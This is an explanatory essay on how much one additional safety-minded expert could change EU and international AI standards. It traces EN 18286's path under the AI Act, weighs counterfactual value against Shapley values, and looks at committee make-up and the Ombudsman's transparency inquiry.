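# How much difference one more safety-minded delegate makes in drafting AI standards

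## What delegates do in AI standards committees

Technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI) set out agreed ways to build, test and manage AI systems. Committees of experts, many of them volunteers, write these standards, some of which carry legal weight. The two committees that matter most here are SC 42, which writes international AI standards for the standards bodies ISO and IEC, and JTC 21, which writes European ones for CEN and CENELEC. JTC 21's main task at present is writing standards for the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks.

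An expert who wants AI to be safer can apply to join an AI standards committee and could be in a drafting meeting next month. To estimate how that person would affect the published standard, we first need to know what committee members do and how long they can change the text. Here, a delegate is anyone who takes part in drafting a standard. A safety-minded delegate is one whose main aim is to reduce serious harm from AI rather than to serve an employer's commercial interest.

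### Standards and their legal weight

ISO and IEC define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, adopt that definition and sort standards by the problem they solve. Some make products work together, as a shared rail gauge does for trains, but AI companies have shown fairly little demand for these. Far more effort has gone into standards meant to make AI safer or more ethical, or to help companies satisfy several countries' rules at once. Companies usually need an outside reason to follow a safety standard, such as a law, a customer's demand or a reputation to protect. The 50 AI standards experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed described take-up of international AI standards as low, with exceptions such as ISO/IEC 42001,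 on AI management systems.

European law provides such a reason. A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI (their counterpart for telecommunications) writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, the standard gives presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that anyone who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. According to the Commission's guidance on AI standards, the authorities then bear the burden of proving otherwise. An annex to each cited standard shows companies which clauses cover which requirements of the Act.

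These standards are voluntary. A company may choose another technical solution and demonstrate on its own that it meets the law, as the European Commission notes on its general page about harmonised standards. Doing so takes more work and carries more legal risk, so most providers will probably follow the standard.

The Commission has requested AI Act standards only for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or works as a safety component in a machine. By October 2026 it had made no request for general-purpose models, such as the large language models of OpenAI, Google and Mistral. That date comes from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service keeps up to date. The Commission points developers of those models to a Code of Practice instead, which carries no presumption of conformity. A safety-minded delegate who worries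 mainly about frontier models therefore has no harmonised standard on them to draft.

### How a person gets in

Experts usually join through their national standards body, which represents the country in European or international standards work and casts its vote. An expert applies to the body to join its mirror committee, the national group that decides the country's comments and vote on a draft. The body can then nominate the expert to a European or international working group. Mirror committees can be small. Luxembourg's, which follows both JTC 21 and SC 42, had 28 national delegates in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a government data sheet.

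JTC 21 draws people from organisations in more than 20 countries. Participants include large and small businesses, researchers, consumers and NGOs, according to slides its secretariat presented to EU governments in September 2025 (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*). The secretariat also reported that many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting standards, so a newcomer from the AI safety field would not stand out for inexperience.

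Experts can also join through a liaison or stakeholder organisation. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21, including the European Trade Union Confederation, the consumer body ANEC and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. These organisations may comment on drafts but not vote. ANEC's experts worked on the quality management standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Other experts are sent by employers that already belong to a national committee, which is the normal route in the United States.

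Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on which organisations or individuals proposed a given standard and took part in drafting it. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the same complaint (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). One delegate's effect is hard to measure because the evidence of who changed which sentence mostly stays inside the committee.

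### EN 18286, from request to citation

EN 18286 is the first standard to complete the full process under the AI Act. It covers quality management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests, documents and monitors its AI systems. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the final Act appeared in the Official Journal. They accepted the request, with a deadline of April 2025. It covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Commission asked for a new text on quality management because it judged that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, which the committee might otherwise have borrowed, did not fit the Act.

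Inside JTC 21 the job went to working group 2, which deals with operational aspects. Its experts wrote the working draft, proposing wording and arguing over it in meetings. The text is easiest to change at this stage, when it circulates only among the committee and its national mirror committees, and a delegate can still propose a new definition, a whole clause or a different structure.

Delegates argue mostly over the procedures organisations should follow. In a white paper on the technical side of AI Act standards, Galisai (2026) argues that standards covering every sector should set out process obligations and the evidence a company must keep, and leave numerical thresholds to sector-specific documents. EN 18286 covers every sector, and a safety-minded delegate working on it would spend far more time on what an organisation has to check and document than on how often a model may fail.

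JTC 21 missed the April 2025 deadline. The Commission revised the request that June, and the secretariat's slides give August 2026 as the new date. The Parliament's timeline has August 2025, which looks like a mistake, since the committee did not expect its first drafts to be ready for consultation until the end of that year. According to training slides for committee officers (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), CEN and CENELEC also assess a "mature draft", a text ready for enquiry, before they send it out, to get more standards through to citation.

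The draft, then numbered prEN 18286, went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to a standards shop's catalogue entry (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18286*, 2026). During a public enquiry, a draft European standard is open to comments and national bodies vote on it. Each national body runs the consultation in its own country. The Greek body put the draft (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18286*, 2025) on its website, while the German body, DIN (2026), offered a German and English edition from €149.80. Anyone may comment through a national body, but the JTC 21 secretariat has asked those bodies to make sure that comments reflect national consensus, so a lone objection may not reach the committee.

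Comment resolution meetings came next. In these, the working group accepts, changes or rejects each comment, and the agreed changes go into the text. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the approval vote as closing on 11 June 2026, although according to Longterm Wiki, CEN and CENELEC had decided in October 2025 to let some drafts skip a separate final vote. They adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. They announced its publication at the end of July in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

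Under CEN and CENELEC rules, members must then adopt a European standard unchanged as a national standard, so a sentence that survives the process appears in every member country's national standard. Publication alone does not bring presumption of conformity. The Commission explained in its reply to the European Ombudsman that it first reviews the finished text and, if the result is positive, adopts a decision to cite it. For EN 18286, that was Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, published in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es.

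The process took about 41 months from request to citation, and about 29 of those passed before the enquiry opened. A delegate who joined in November 2025 would have found the structure of the text largely settled and worked mainly through comments.

### Experts, delegates, editors and convenors

Experts in a working group contribute technical judgement, propose wording and object to other people's, but they do not speak for their country. In the plenary meetings of JTC 21 or SC 42, national delegates speak for their country by defending the position their mirror committee agreed, even when they privately think it wrong. The same person often does both jobs in different meetings.

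The project editor holds the draft and writes in the agreed changes. Groups often agree on the substance of a change and leave the exact wording for later, so the editor makes many small choices that others then review. European projects also have a project leader, who keeps the work on schedule and prepares material for the meetings, though the same person may also be the editor. The convenor chairs the working group, sets the agenda and judges when the discussion has reached consensus. StandICT.eu, an EU-backed fellowship programme for standards experts, lists one of its fellows, Christian Grafenauer of Germany, as convenor on its EN 18286 page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

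Some participants do not draft. Danish Standards, the Danish national body, provides the secretariat of JTC 21. Several EU officials attend plenary, working group and task group meetings as "European Counsellors" and point out early where a text departs from the AI Act.

Suppose an expert wants providers to record near misses as well as incidents. She sends a proposed sentence to the working group. The convenor puts it on the agenda, other experts amend it, and the editor adds it to the draft if nobody keeps up a serious objection. If the group rejects it, she can ask her mirror committee to submit the same sentence as a national comment during the enquiry, and the working group then has to deal with it formally. She is one of perhaps a few dozen members of the mirror committee, which also decides the country's vote. If she were the editor, she would also work on the draft every week, which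 would give her a different kind of influence but take much more work.

### The international and American routes

Working groups in SC 42 operate in much the same way. National bodies nominate experts, a convenor runs the meetings and an editor maintains the text. The draft goes through more formal rounds: a working draft, a committee draft on which national bodies comment, a draft international standard on which they vote, and sometimes a final draft. The larger differences are in how a project starts and how countries use the result. An ISO/IEC project starts when a national body or a committee proposes it and enough countries support it, without a request from the Commission. Countries may adopt the finished standard, modify it or not use it.

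By Portail Qualité's count, SC 42 had 44 published standards and 48 under development in July 2026, while JTC 21 had 18 and 35. Text also moves between the two committees, because agreements such as the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO allow a European standard to refer to an international one or adopt it whole. The Commission prefers international standards where they fit the Act. Both committees had a project on AI logging in July 2026, so a delegate with views on logging might have to follow both. A sentence the delegate got into an SC 42 standard could later reach European law without anyone in JTC 21 having drafted it.

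In the United States, people take part in SC 42's work through INCITS, a standards organisation for information technology whose AI committee prepares the American position. The committee's members are organisations that pay annual fees, mainly companies but also some government agencies and universities. A person normally takes part as a member's representative, so an independent safety researcher needs an organisation willing to join and pay before they can comment on drafts.

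### Which drafts are still open

Most of the AI Act standards programme was unfinished in late 2026. EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard in place when the Parliament's researchers updated their timeline on 21 October. The table combines that update with Portail Qualité's July list and the enquiry draft of the risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). "In development" can mean any stage from a working draft to comment resolution.

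| Document | Subject | Latest status, as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry draft dated May 2026; still in development |
| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development |
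| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development |

In 2026 the EU gave the committee more time by postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Individual drafts can close much sooner. EN 18286 took about seven and a half months from the start of its enquiry to the end of its approval vote. At the same pace, the vote on the risk management standard, probably the one a safety-minded delegate would most want to shape, would end between mid-December 2026 and mid-January 2027. JTC 21 has missed dates before and may miss this one, but an expert who joins next month will probably find that text nearly closed to changes.

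## What counterfactual value means

Counterfactual value is the difference between what happens if a person takes a role and what would have happened otherwise. A delegate to a standards committee may write a dozen sentences of a standard, but some of them would have been included anyway, because a colleague would have proposed something close. Her counterfactual value includes only the changes that depend on her being there.

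Counterfactual value is easy to confuse with total contribution, average contribution and credit. Suppose 20 people write a standard that prevents 100 units of harm. One delegate drafted clauses that account for 15 of those units, which is her total contribution. The average contribution per member is 5. Credit is the recognition she deserves, and colleagues might give her a lot of it for working late on the hardest clause. If the others would have written clauses worth 13 of her 15 units without her, her counterfactual value is 2.

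The average can overstate or understate counterfactual value, though it is the most tempting substitute because it needs no guess about what others would have done. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) shows both errors. In one example, flood-waters have trapped a hundred miners, and the weight of four people on a platform will lift them out. Five people are available. Dividing the credit equally gives each of them 20 lives, so a fifth person who relied on that figure would stay at the platform even if she could save ten other people by going elsewhere. Those ten would die, although the other four could have rescued the miners without her. In another version, only four people are available and the rescue needs all of them. Each person's share is now 25 lives, so someone who relied on that figure would leave to save 50 people alone somewhere else, and the hundred miners would die.

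The underlying reason, which Kagan (2011) gives in *Do I Make a Difference?*, is that a person's share of what a group achieves has no particular connection to the results of her own act. A committee that already has several experts on testing AI models is like the platform with five people, while a committee with none may be like the platform with four.

### The formula

The value of joining a committee can be written as:

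**Value of joining = Σ (p1 − p0) × w − A**

The sum covers the clauses the committee could still change. For each one, p1 is the chance that the committee publishes the safer version if the delegate joins, and p0 is the chance if she does not. The clause's worth, w, is how much better the safer version is than the wording that would otherwise appear. A is the value of the best other use of her time, in the same units as w. The numbers below are invented.

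| Safer clause | p0 | p1 | w | (p1 − p0) × w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record near misses as well as incidents | 0.40 | 0.50 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Have outside experts test the system before sale | 0.05 | 0.06 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Keep logs in a searchable format | 0.90 | 0.90 | 5 | 0 |

The total is 2 units before we subtract A. She might spend most of her hours on the logging clause and make no difference to it. An entry can also be negative, for example if she proposes so much that the group loses patience and rejects a clause it would otherwise have accepted. If two clauses would prevent the same accident, they should share one row, or the sum counts that accident twice.

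The value of p0 depends on replaceability, which is how far someone else would have done the same work. For the clause on near misses, suppose a consumer organisation can send one expert. If she declines, there is an even chance that the organisation finds someone just as good, who would also bring the chance of the safer clause to 0.5. Otherwise the place stays empty and the chance of the safer clause is 0.3. Averaging the two gives the p0 of 0.4 in the table. Because a replacement would be just as good, her whole effect on this clause comes from the risk that the organisation would find no one.

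A has to be counterfactual too. Say her alternative is a research job in which she would do work worth 20 units, while the runner-up for that job would do work worth 19. Then A is 1, and joining the committee is better by 1 unit. If she set A to 20, the committee would look worse by 18 units and she would turn it down, only because she had accounted for who would replace her on the committee but not in the research job.

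### How much replaceability matters in a career

The standard illustration comes from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations adds fewer than a hundred to the number of lives saved, because another surgeon would probably have taken the job if she had not. Some readers went further and concluded that a good job hardly matters, or that a harmful job is harmless, since somebody else would do it.

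80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) retracts much of that. The original argument shows only that the true effect is smaller than the visible one, and the true effect may still be large. An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, or its first choice may be much better than its second. A runner-up who isn't hired does something else, which may also be useful. 80,000 Hours apologised for sometimes oversimplifying, which may have put people off jobs at high-impact organisations.

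The article has no figures on how often posts go unfilled. It relies on employers' reports that hiring is hard, which give us a reason not to assume that p0 is close to p1 but little help in estimating either. It recommends asking the employer what would happen if you said no. A would-be delegate can ask her national standards body or the organisation that would send her.

The replacement's values matter as well as her skills. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* covers jobs in which the next-best candidate would want much the same things, such as charity work or uncontroversial parts of the civil service. It excludes party politics because rivals there may want opposite things. Standards committees could resemble either. If the replacement also cares about preventing serious harm, p0 is high. If the replacement's employer would prefer to leave the clause out, p0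 may be lower than if the seat were empty. The argument from hiring also assumes that one person's arrival keeps another out. Where a committee can admit one more expert without turning anyone away, p0 depends on whether the existing members would raise the same point.

### Two delegates and one missing clause

Suppose a draft standard lacks a clause on near misses that would be worth 10 units. Only Ana and Ben would notice, and either could get the clause in alone. If Ana stays at home, Ben gets it in, so her p1 and p0 are both 1 and her counterfactual value is zero. The same is true of Ben. But if both stay at home, the standard is published without the clause and the 10 units are lost.

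Parfit describes a case in which five people stand on a platform to save a hundred miners, although four would be enough. No single person makes a difference, because the other four would have saved the miners anyway. Parfit keeps the counterfactual test for single acts but adds that an act can also be what someone ought to do because it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit people.

Another answer, from game theory, is the Shapley value. A member's Shapley value is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the members could join. Whichever of Ana and Ben joins first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 5, or half the value of the clause. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, uses the invention of calculus as an example. Newton and Leibniz each have a counterfactual value of zero, since either would have invented it without the other, but a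 Shapley value of one half.

Real colleagues are less reliable than Ben. If each of the two has an independent 80% chance of noticing the gap, Ana raises the chance of the clause from 0.80 to 0.96. Her counterfactual value is 1.6 units and her Shapley value is 4.8. If Ana also thinks there is only a 50% chance that Ben will join, her p0 falls to 0.40, her p1 is 0.88, and her counterfactual value becomes 4.8 as well. The two values match because, with two people, the Shapley value is the simple average of a person's counterfactual value when the other is present and when the other is absent. Ana should use that equal weighting only if Ben is as likely to join as not.

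### Shapley values in career choice

Sempere recommends Shapley values partly because they always add up to the total value produced. Counterfactual values often do not, and he shows how this can lead people to choose worse projects. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while Q and R need $1,000 each and produce 10 units apiece. If each expects the other to give to P, each has a counterfactual value of 15 from giving to P and 10 from funding Q or R, so both choose P. Together they produce 15 units, but they could have produced 20 by funding Q and R. Shapley values favor the separate projects, since each person gets 7.5 from P and 10 from Q or R.

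*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) defends the counterfactual view with a similar case, and its reply works for Alice too. She has to ask what Bob would do if she pulled out. If he would then fund R, pulling out leads to 20 units and staying leads to 15, so leaving is also better on the counterfactual test. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P and cannot get it back, she should complete P, because 15 is more than 10. If she simply compared Shapley values, 7.5 against 10, she would choose Q and waste Bob's money. She could avoid that by treating Bob's payment as fixed, but then only her choice is left in the calculation, and her Shapley value equals her counterfactual value.

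The stronger case for Shapley values is about people who are all still deciding and who react to one another. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls them "indisputably correct" for situations with cooperation, but the example of Ana and Ben shows that this goes too far. In the version where both would certainly notice the gap, each might also have other work worth 3 units. If each compares a half-share of 5 with the 3, both join, and the total is 10. If each assumes the other will join, both stay away, and the total is 6. The best plan is for one to join and the other to do the other work, for a total of 13. They can find this plan by talking to each other and comparing the totals, without dividing the value between them.

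Sempere's hiring example raises a similar problem. An organisation has a post worth 100 units and three equally good applicants with nothing else to do. The organisation's Shapley value is 75, and each applicant's is 8.33. Suppose one applicant is then offered a job worth 5 units that nobody else would do. If she compared the 5 units with her Shapley value of 8.33, she would turn down the offer and keep applying for the post. But one of the other two would fill the post without her, so the world would lose 5 units if she turned down the offer.

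The figures also depend on how we group people. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity sends out vaccination reminders and 500,000 more people get vaccinated. Its Shapley value is 250,000 people if we count the government as one participant, but about 45,000 if we count ten government bodies that all had to do their part, even though the charity did the same work. A delegate could likewise change her own Shapley value by counting her country's mirror committee as one participant or as 28. Sempere (2020) concedes in *Shapley Values II* that grouping matters, and adds that Shapley values do not reward effort. Someone who only telephones a volunteer can get as much credit as someone who does half the work.

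The counterfactual value is therefore the right measure for an expert deciding whether to join, provided she thinks honestly about how others would respond. Shapley values suit other tasks, such as dividing the credit for a finished standard among several fellows so that a funder does not count the same clause twice. A reader's comment under *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* makes the same distinction between dividing credit and deciding what to do. The average contribution is useful mainly for judging whether the whole committee was worthwhile.

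### Thresholds and slack

Most of what a delegate does may change nothing. She may comment on issues that the group would have resolved the same way without her, and attend meetings whose outcome was never in doubt. Her expected value can still be sizeable if a few of her contributions change a lot.

Kagan illustrates the general argument with a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. A shopper who buys one chicken will probably not affect the next order, but there is a 1 in 25 chance that her purchase brings the day's sales to an exact multiple of 25 and causes an order for 25 more. On average she causes one extra chicken to be raised and killed, just as if the butcher replaced each bird as he sold it. Parfit reasons the same way about voting in a US presidential election. He puts the chance that a voter in a large marginal state decides the result at about one in a hundred million.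 With 200 million Americans affected, voting is worth it if the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half the burden of voting. Similarly, the delegate adds only one percentage point to the chances of the clause on outside testing in the table above, but that clause contributes as much as the clause on near misses.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that real systems have slack. He imagines a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if sales passed 18,000. A customer who knows this also knows that one more sale will almost certainly not reach the threshold. The expected effect of buying a shirt is therefore close to zero, far below the average of one shirt printed per shirt bought. Budolfson argues that the chance of making a difference depends much more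 on how far away the threshold is than on how many people are involved.

A working group can usually finish its draft with one expert fewer. One more delegate will not defeat a clause that has broad support or save one that most members dislike.

Hedden argues in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that slack moves thresholds further apart without removing them, so a shopper who doesn't know where they are should still expect to have roughly the average effect. Hedden accepts that better information changes this, and that voters with good polling data can know their election is not close. Kagan also accepts that a shopper who knew for certain that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day could buy the 67th without affecting the order.

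A delegate hears who objects to what, so she is more like the voter with polling data than the shopper, and Budolfson's objection is a serious one for committees. The butcher also has to restock roughly what he sells, so the shopper's small chance of changing his order is offset by the size of the change. But a clause isn't worth ten times as much just because it is ten times harder to change. To find the expected value of one more member, we therefore have to estimate p1 − p0 for the actual clauses, rather than divide the value of the standard by the size of its committee.

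Knowing which clauses are still open also helps the delegate choose where to spend her time. Suppose a draft has 30 clauses that matter for safety, each worth 10 units, and the group has already decided 27 of them. If she can add ten percentage points to the chance of each of the other three, her work on the draft is worth 3 units. She would get much less by spreading the same effort over all 30. Before she joins, though, she may not know whether a draft has three open clauses or none.

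A small group might overcome the slack when one person cannot. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) asks how many people would have to change their behaviour to do so. If three new delegates could change the outcome of a discussion about a clause but one could not, a lone newcomer's value on that clause is zero unless two others are coming or she can persuade them to come. Parfit would say that she ought to persuade them if she can.

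Slack also matters less for some contributions than for others. A fourth objection to a clause that three experts already oppose adds very little. But if only one delegate knows that a company could pass a required test by training its model on the test questions, she may get the clause changed on her own by explaining this.

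## Who would do the work otherwise

A safety-minded delegate who joins JTC 21 seldom takes a place from anyone. Interested people can always register with their national body and ask to take part, according to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), and many have. More than 100 people attended the February 2024 plenary in person or online, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). About 200 registered for the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen, according to ETUC's December 2025 edition, though some may not have attended.

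How much a new delegate adds depends on whether, and when, someone already on the committee would have raised the same point. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good proposal has a 50% chance of success if someone makes it while the working group is still writing the draft, and 20% if it first comes up at the public enquiry. If a colleague would have made the proposal just as early, the new delegate adds nothing to its chance of success. If the colleague would have made it only at the enquiry, she adds 30 percentage points. If nobody else would have made it, she adds the full 50.

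She usually won't know which of these is true. If she puts the chances at 60%, 25% and 15%, she adds 15 percentage points on average. That is less than a third of what she would claim if she assumed that nobody else would speak up.

### Which points have another advocate

If one delegate doesn't raise a point that the AI Act plainly requires, someone else probably will. In February 2026 the Commission had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act's implementation. A year earlier, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their scope and the level of detail in their technical requirements. The Commission now also checks each standard it has requested before the public enquiry starts.

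Those officials have a limited job, however. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the text satisfies the law. If a robustness test misses an important kind of attack, an official may not notice, or may decide that the Act leaves the choice of test to the experts. So a delegate who understands the attack is harder to replace than one who has read the Act closely.

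Consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses also have their own representatives. The consumer body ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. One of these organisations might well propose a clause on recording near misses, since it would help protect workers and consumers. They are less likely to notice that an AI system could behave better in testing than in use. The new delegate may not be the only one to notice this, though, because people from the non-profit SaferAI attended the Copenhagen plenary as members of national delegations.

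The definition of risk is an example of a point that people raised late. International AI standards used a definition that covers risks to an organisation, including risks to its profits. An expert active in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, that nobody in SC 42 had challenged it until JTC 21 began to apply it to the AI Act. By then SC 42 had written several standards around it. The group's *Bias baked in* also reports that a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that uses this idea of risk, delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. One objection in SC 42 a few years earlier might have avoided some of that, if the committee had listened.

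A safety-minded delegate may generally be harder to replace in SC 42 than in the European committee. People who had worked in both described SC 42 as almost entirely Big Tech, and the stakeholder organisations with a guaranteed role in Europe have no automatic right to take part in SC 42. One expert said that lobbying by technology companies often kept ISO/IEC provisions as recommendations, because requirements cost industry money. A proposal to turn "should" into "shall" may therefore have no other sponsor there, though it would meet more resistance.

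### Many comments and few drafters

JTC 21 receives plenty of comments. The enquiry on the quality management standard drew 1,288, according to the February 2026 edition of the ETUC newsletter. In late 2025 the group working on risk management was also reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider how it had handled earlier comments.

The committee drafting the standards seems to lack people who can write the text. At the Copenhagen plenary, Commission representatives attributed the long delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. ETUC's newsletter reported from that meeting that the project on datasets needed more contributions and that the working group had just relaunched the editorial team for the conformity assessment standard. The group had also set aside material for a catalogue of AI risks so that it could finish the risk management standard sooner.

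An anonymous officer on one national AI committee described the same problem to Corporate Europe Observatory. National committees can list dozens of members, or more than a hundred, but the officer said that about twenty people keep track of the work and "maximum five" write the standards. This is one person's estimate. Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed just over ten people involved in European AI standards and was looking for evidence of corporate dominance, so its interviewees may not be typical. Still, the estimate fits the Commission's complaint and the call for contributions on datasets.

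If it is roughly right, a sixth regular drafter would make much more difference than a 101st member who sends in comments. She could finish text months sooner, or address a safety problem that a hurried colleague would have overlooked. But she would need the right expertise. The Commission was complaining about a lack of technical skills, and a specialist in AI policy would not fill a gap in dataset statistics.

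A shortage of experts also explains only part of the delay. The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 was about what the standard should do, and some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that large companies were content to let it drag on. Another capable drafter can speed up a task that nobody has had time for, but she may just add one more position to reconcile where the group is split.

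Her membership doesn't take anyone else's place, but her comments can also take time from other people's. JTC 21's new calendar sets strict time limits on comment resolution. If a working group has 40 hours for 400 disputed comments, it has six minutes for each. Ten more from her would take an hour from the others, including any that matter more for safety.

AI tools could make comments even more plentiful. A language model can list a draft's apparent weaknesses in minutes, so somebody else is now more likely to send in the obvious ones. There seems to be no published evidence yet on how many comments on AI standards people write this way, or whether working groups accept them. CEN and CENELEC's rules against sharing working documents outside the committee may deter experts from giving an unpublished draft to a commercial chatbot. For now, it seems reasonable to assume that AI tools have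 made it easier to replace a delegate who only points out unclear wording, but probably not one who knows from experience how a test fails and can defend a better one in the meeting.

### Who sits on the committee

Whether colleagues would raise a safety point depends partly on who employs them, and nobody has published a complete list of participants. Corporate Europe Observatory tried to make one around the end of 2024 and found 143 people. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, then added people whom others had named as participants and a few they found elsewhere online.

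| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for American companies, including four at Microsoft and four at IBM.

The researchers acknowledged that the list was incomplete and that they could not confirm every membership, but they saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports membership online. There may well be one, because a consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while a civil servant has little to gain from it.

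In January 2025 the European Commission accepted that industry was still the majority. It put the number of registered experts at more than 200 and said it had no official breakdown. By February 2026, however, it had told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, citing a survey that JTC 21's inclusiveness task group had launched in March 2025.

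Of the 195 people who could have answered that survey, 146 did. ETUC, which provides the newsletter's secretariat, cautions that the sample may not be representative. Both counts could be right.

The missing answers could account for the whole difference. A majority of the 146 people who replied could be as few as 74, which would leave 72 from companies. If 35 of the 49 people who did not reply also worked for companies, companies would account for 55% of all 195 people, the same share as in Corporate Europe Observatory's count.

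The categories may also differ. A self-employed consultant could truthfully tick "independent" in the survey, while Corporate Europe Observatory would count the same person under consultancies. Without the consultancies, corporations are only 38% of its list. Some of those consultants work for Deloitte or Ernst & Young and would hardly call themselves independent, but not all of them would have to for corporations to lose their majority.

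Companies and the consultants they pay probably make up about half of the committee, though neither source supports a more exact figure. The Commission's figure for the other half groups officials, professors and campaigners together, so it is of limited use in judging who else would do a safety-minded delegate's work. Corporate Europe Observatory found only 13 people from civil society, and most of the organisations known to take part work on consumer rights, labour or discrimination.

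The evidence is firmer for national committees that publish their members. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. An independent safety researcher who joined that committee would raise the number from civil society to three, out of 90 members.

Headcounts also don't show which people are working together. One expert described how people from seven countries raised their hands to make very similar points, and all turned out to have the same line manager. Several interviewees said large companies join the national bodies of every country where they have an office. A convenor judging consensus may therefore mistake one company's position for several independent opinions. The civil society experts said they were very active in the working groups and were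 making a difference to the protection of fundamental rights.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the records are closed. CEN and CENELEC publish neither minutes nor lists of participants, and under their code of conduct, participants must not reveal who else took part or whom they work for. Consultants do not have to declare their clients publicly. Committee members can read the minutes and the membership list on an internal platform, but the list shows only which national body appointed each expert. The European Commission has access to the same platform and says it does not hold information on the experts' other affiliations either.

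Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose whom they represent, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests on the committee. It suggested rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission on new laws.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, since a standard has legal effect only once the Official Journal cites it, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also rejected the comparison with expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said the same rule in JTC 21 would exclude the companies that build AI systems, along with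 their expertise.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not fully satisfied. In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on access to finished standards but not on whether the public may see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about what the Commission could legally require of the standards bodies.

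The European Ombudsman's decision, dated 25 November 2026, found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions, which she announced on 27 November.

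Suggestions of this kind do not bind the Commission, so the lists may stay closed for some time. Meanwhile, someone thinking of joining has to ask a convenor or a national body's AI officer, who may be willing to say which subjects lack drafters without naming anybody. She would learn more from that than from a table of employers. ETUC's *STAND Newsletter* (2025) mentions a plan to compare the survey's answers with plenary attendance records, which would at least help to distinguish people who attend from those who are only on the list.

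### Time, fees and travel

Doing useful work on the committee is expensive, even though joining is easy. ETUC wrote in slides for a CEN and CENELEC (2026) seminar for committee officers that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. Natalia Giorgi, who represents ETUC in standards work, said that gathering her members' feedback and attending the meetings is a full-time job.

The Copenhagen plenary lasted four days. The working group on quality management then scheduled a five-day meeting in London for early March 2026 to deal with disputed comments, and a three-day online plenary followed a week later. An expert who attended all three would have spent 12 working days in meetings in less than four months. Reading the 1,288 comments on the draft at two minutes each would have taken another 43 hours. She could read only the comments on the clauses she cares about, but then she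 would know less about which other clauses were in danger.

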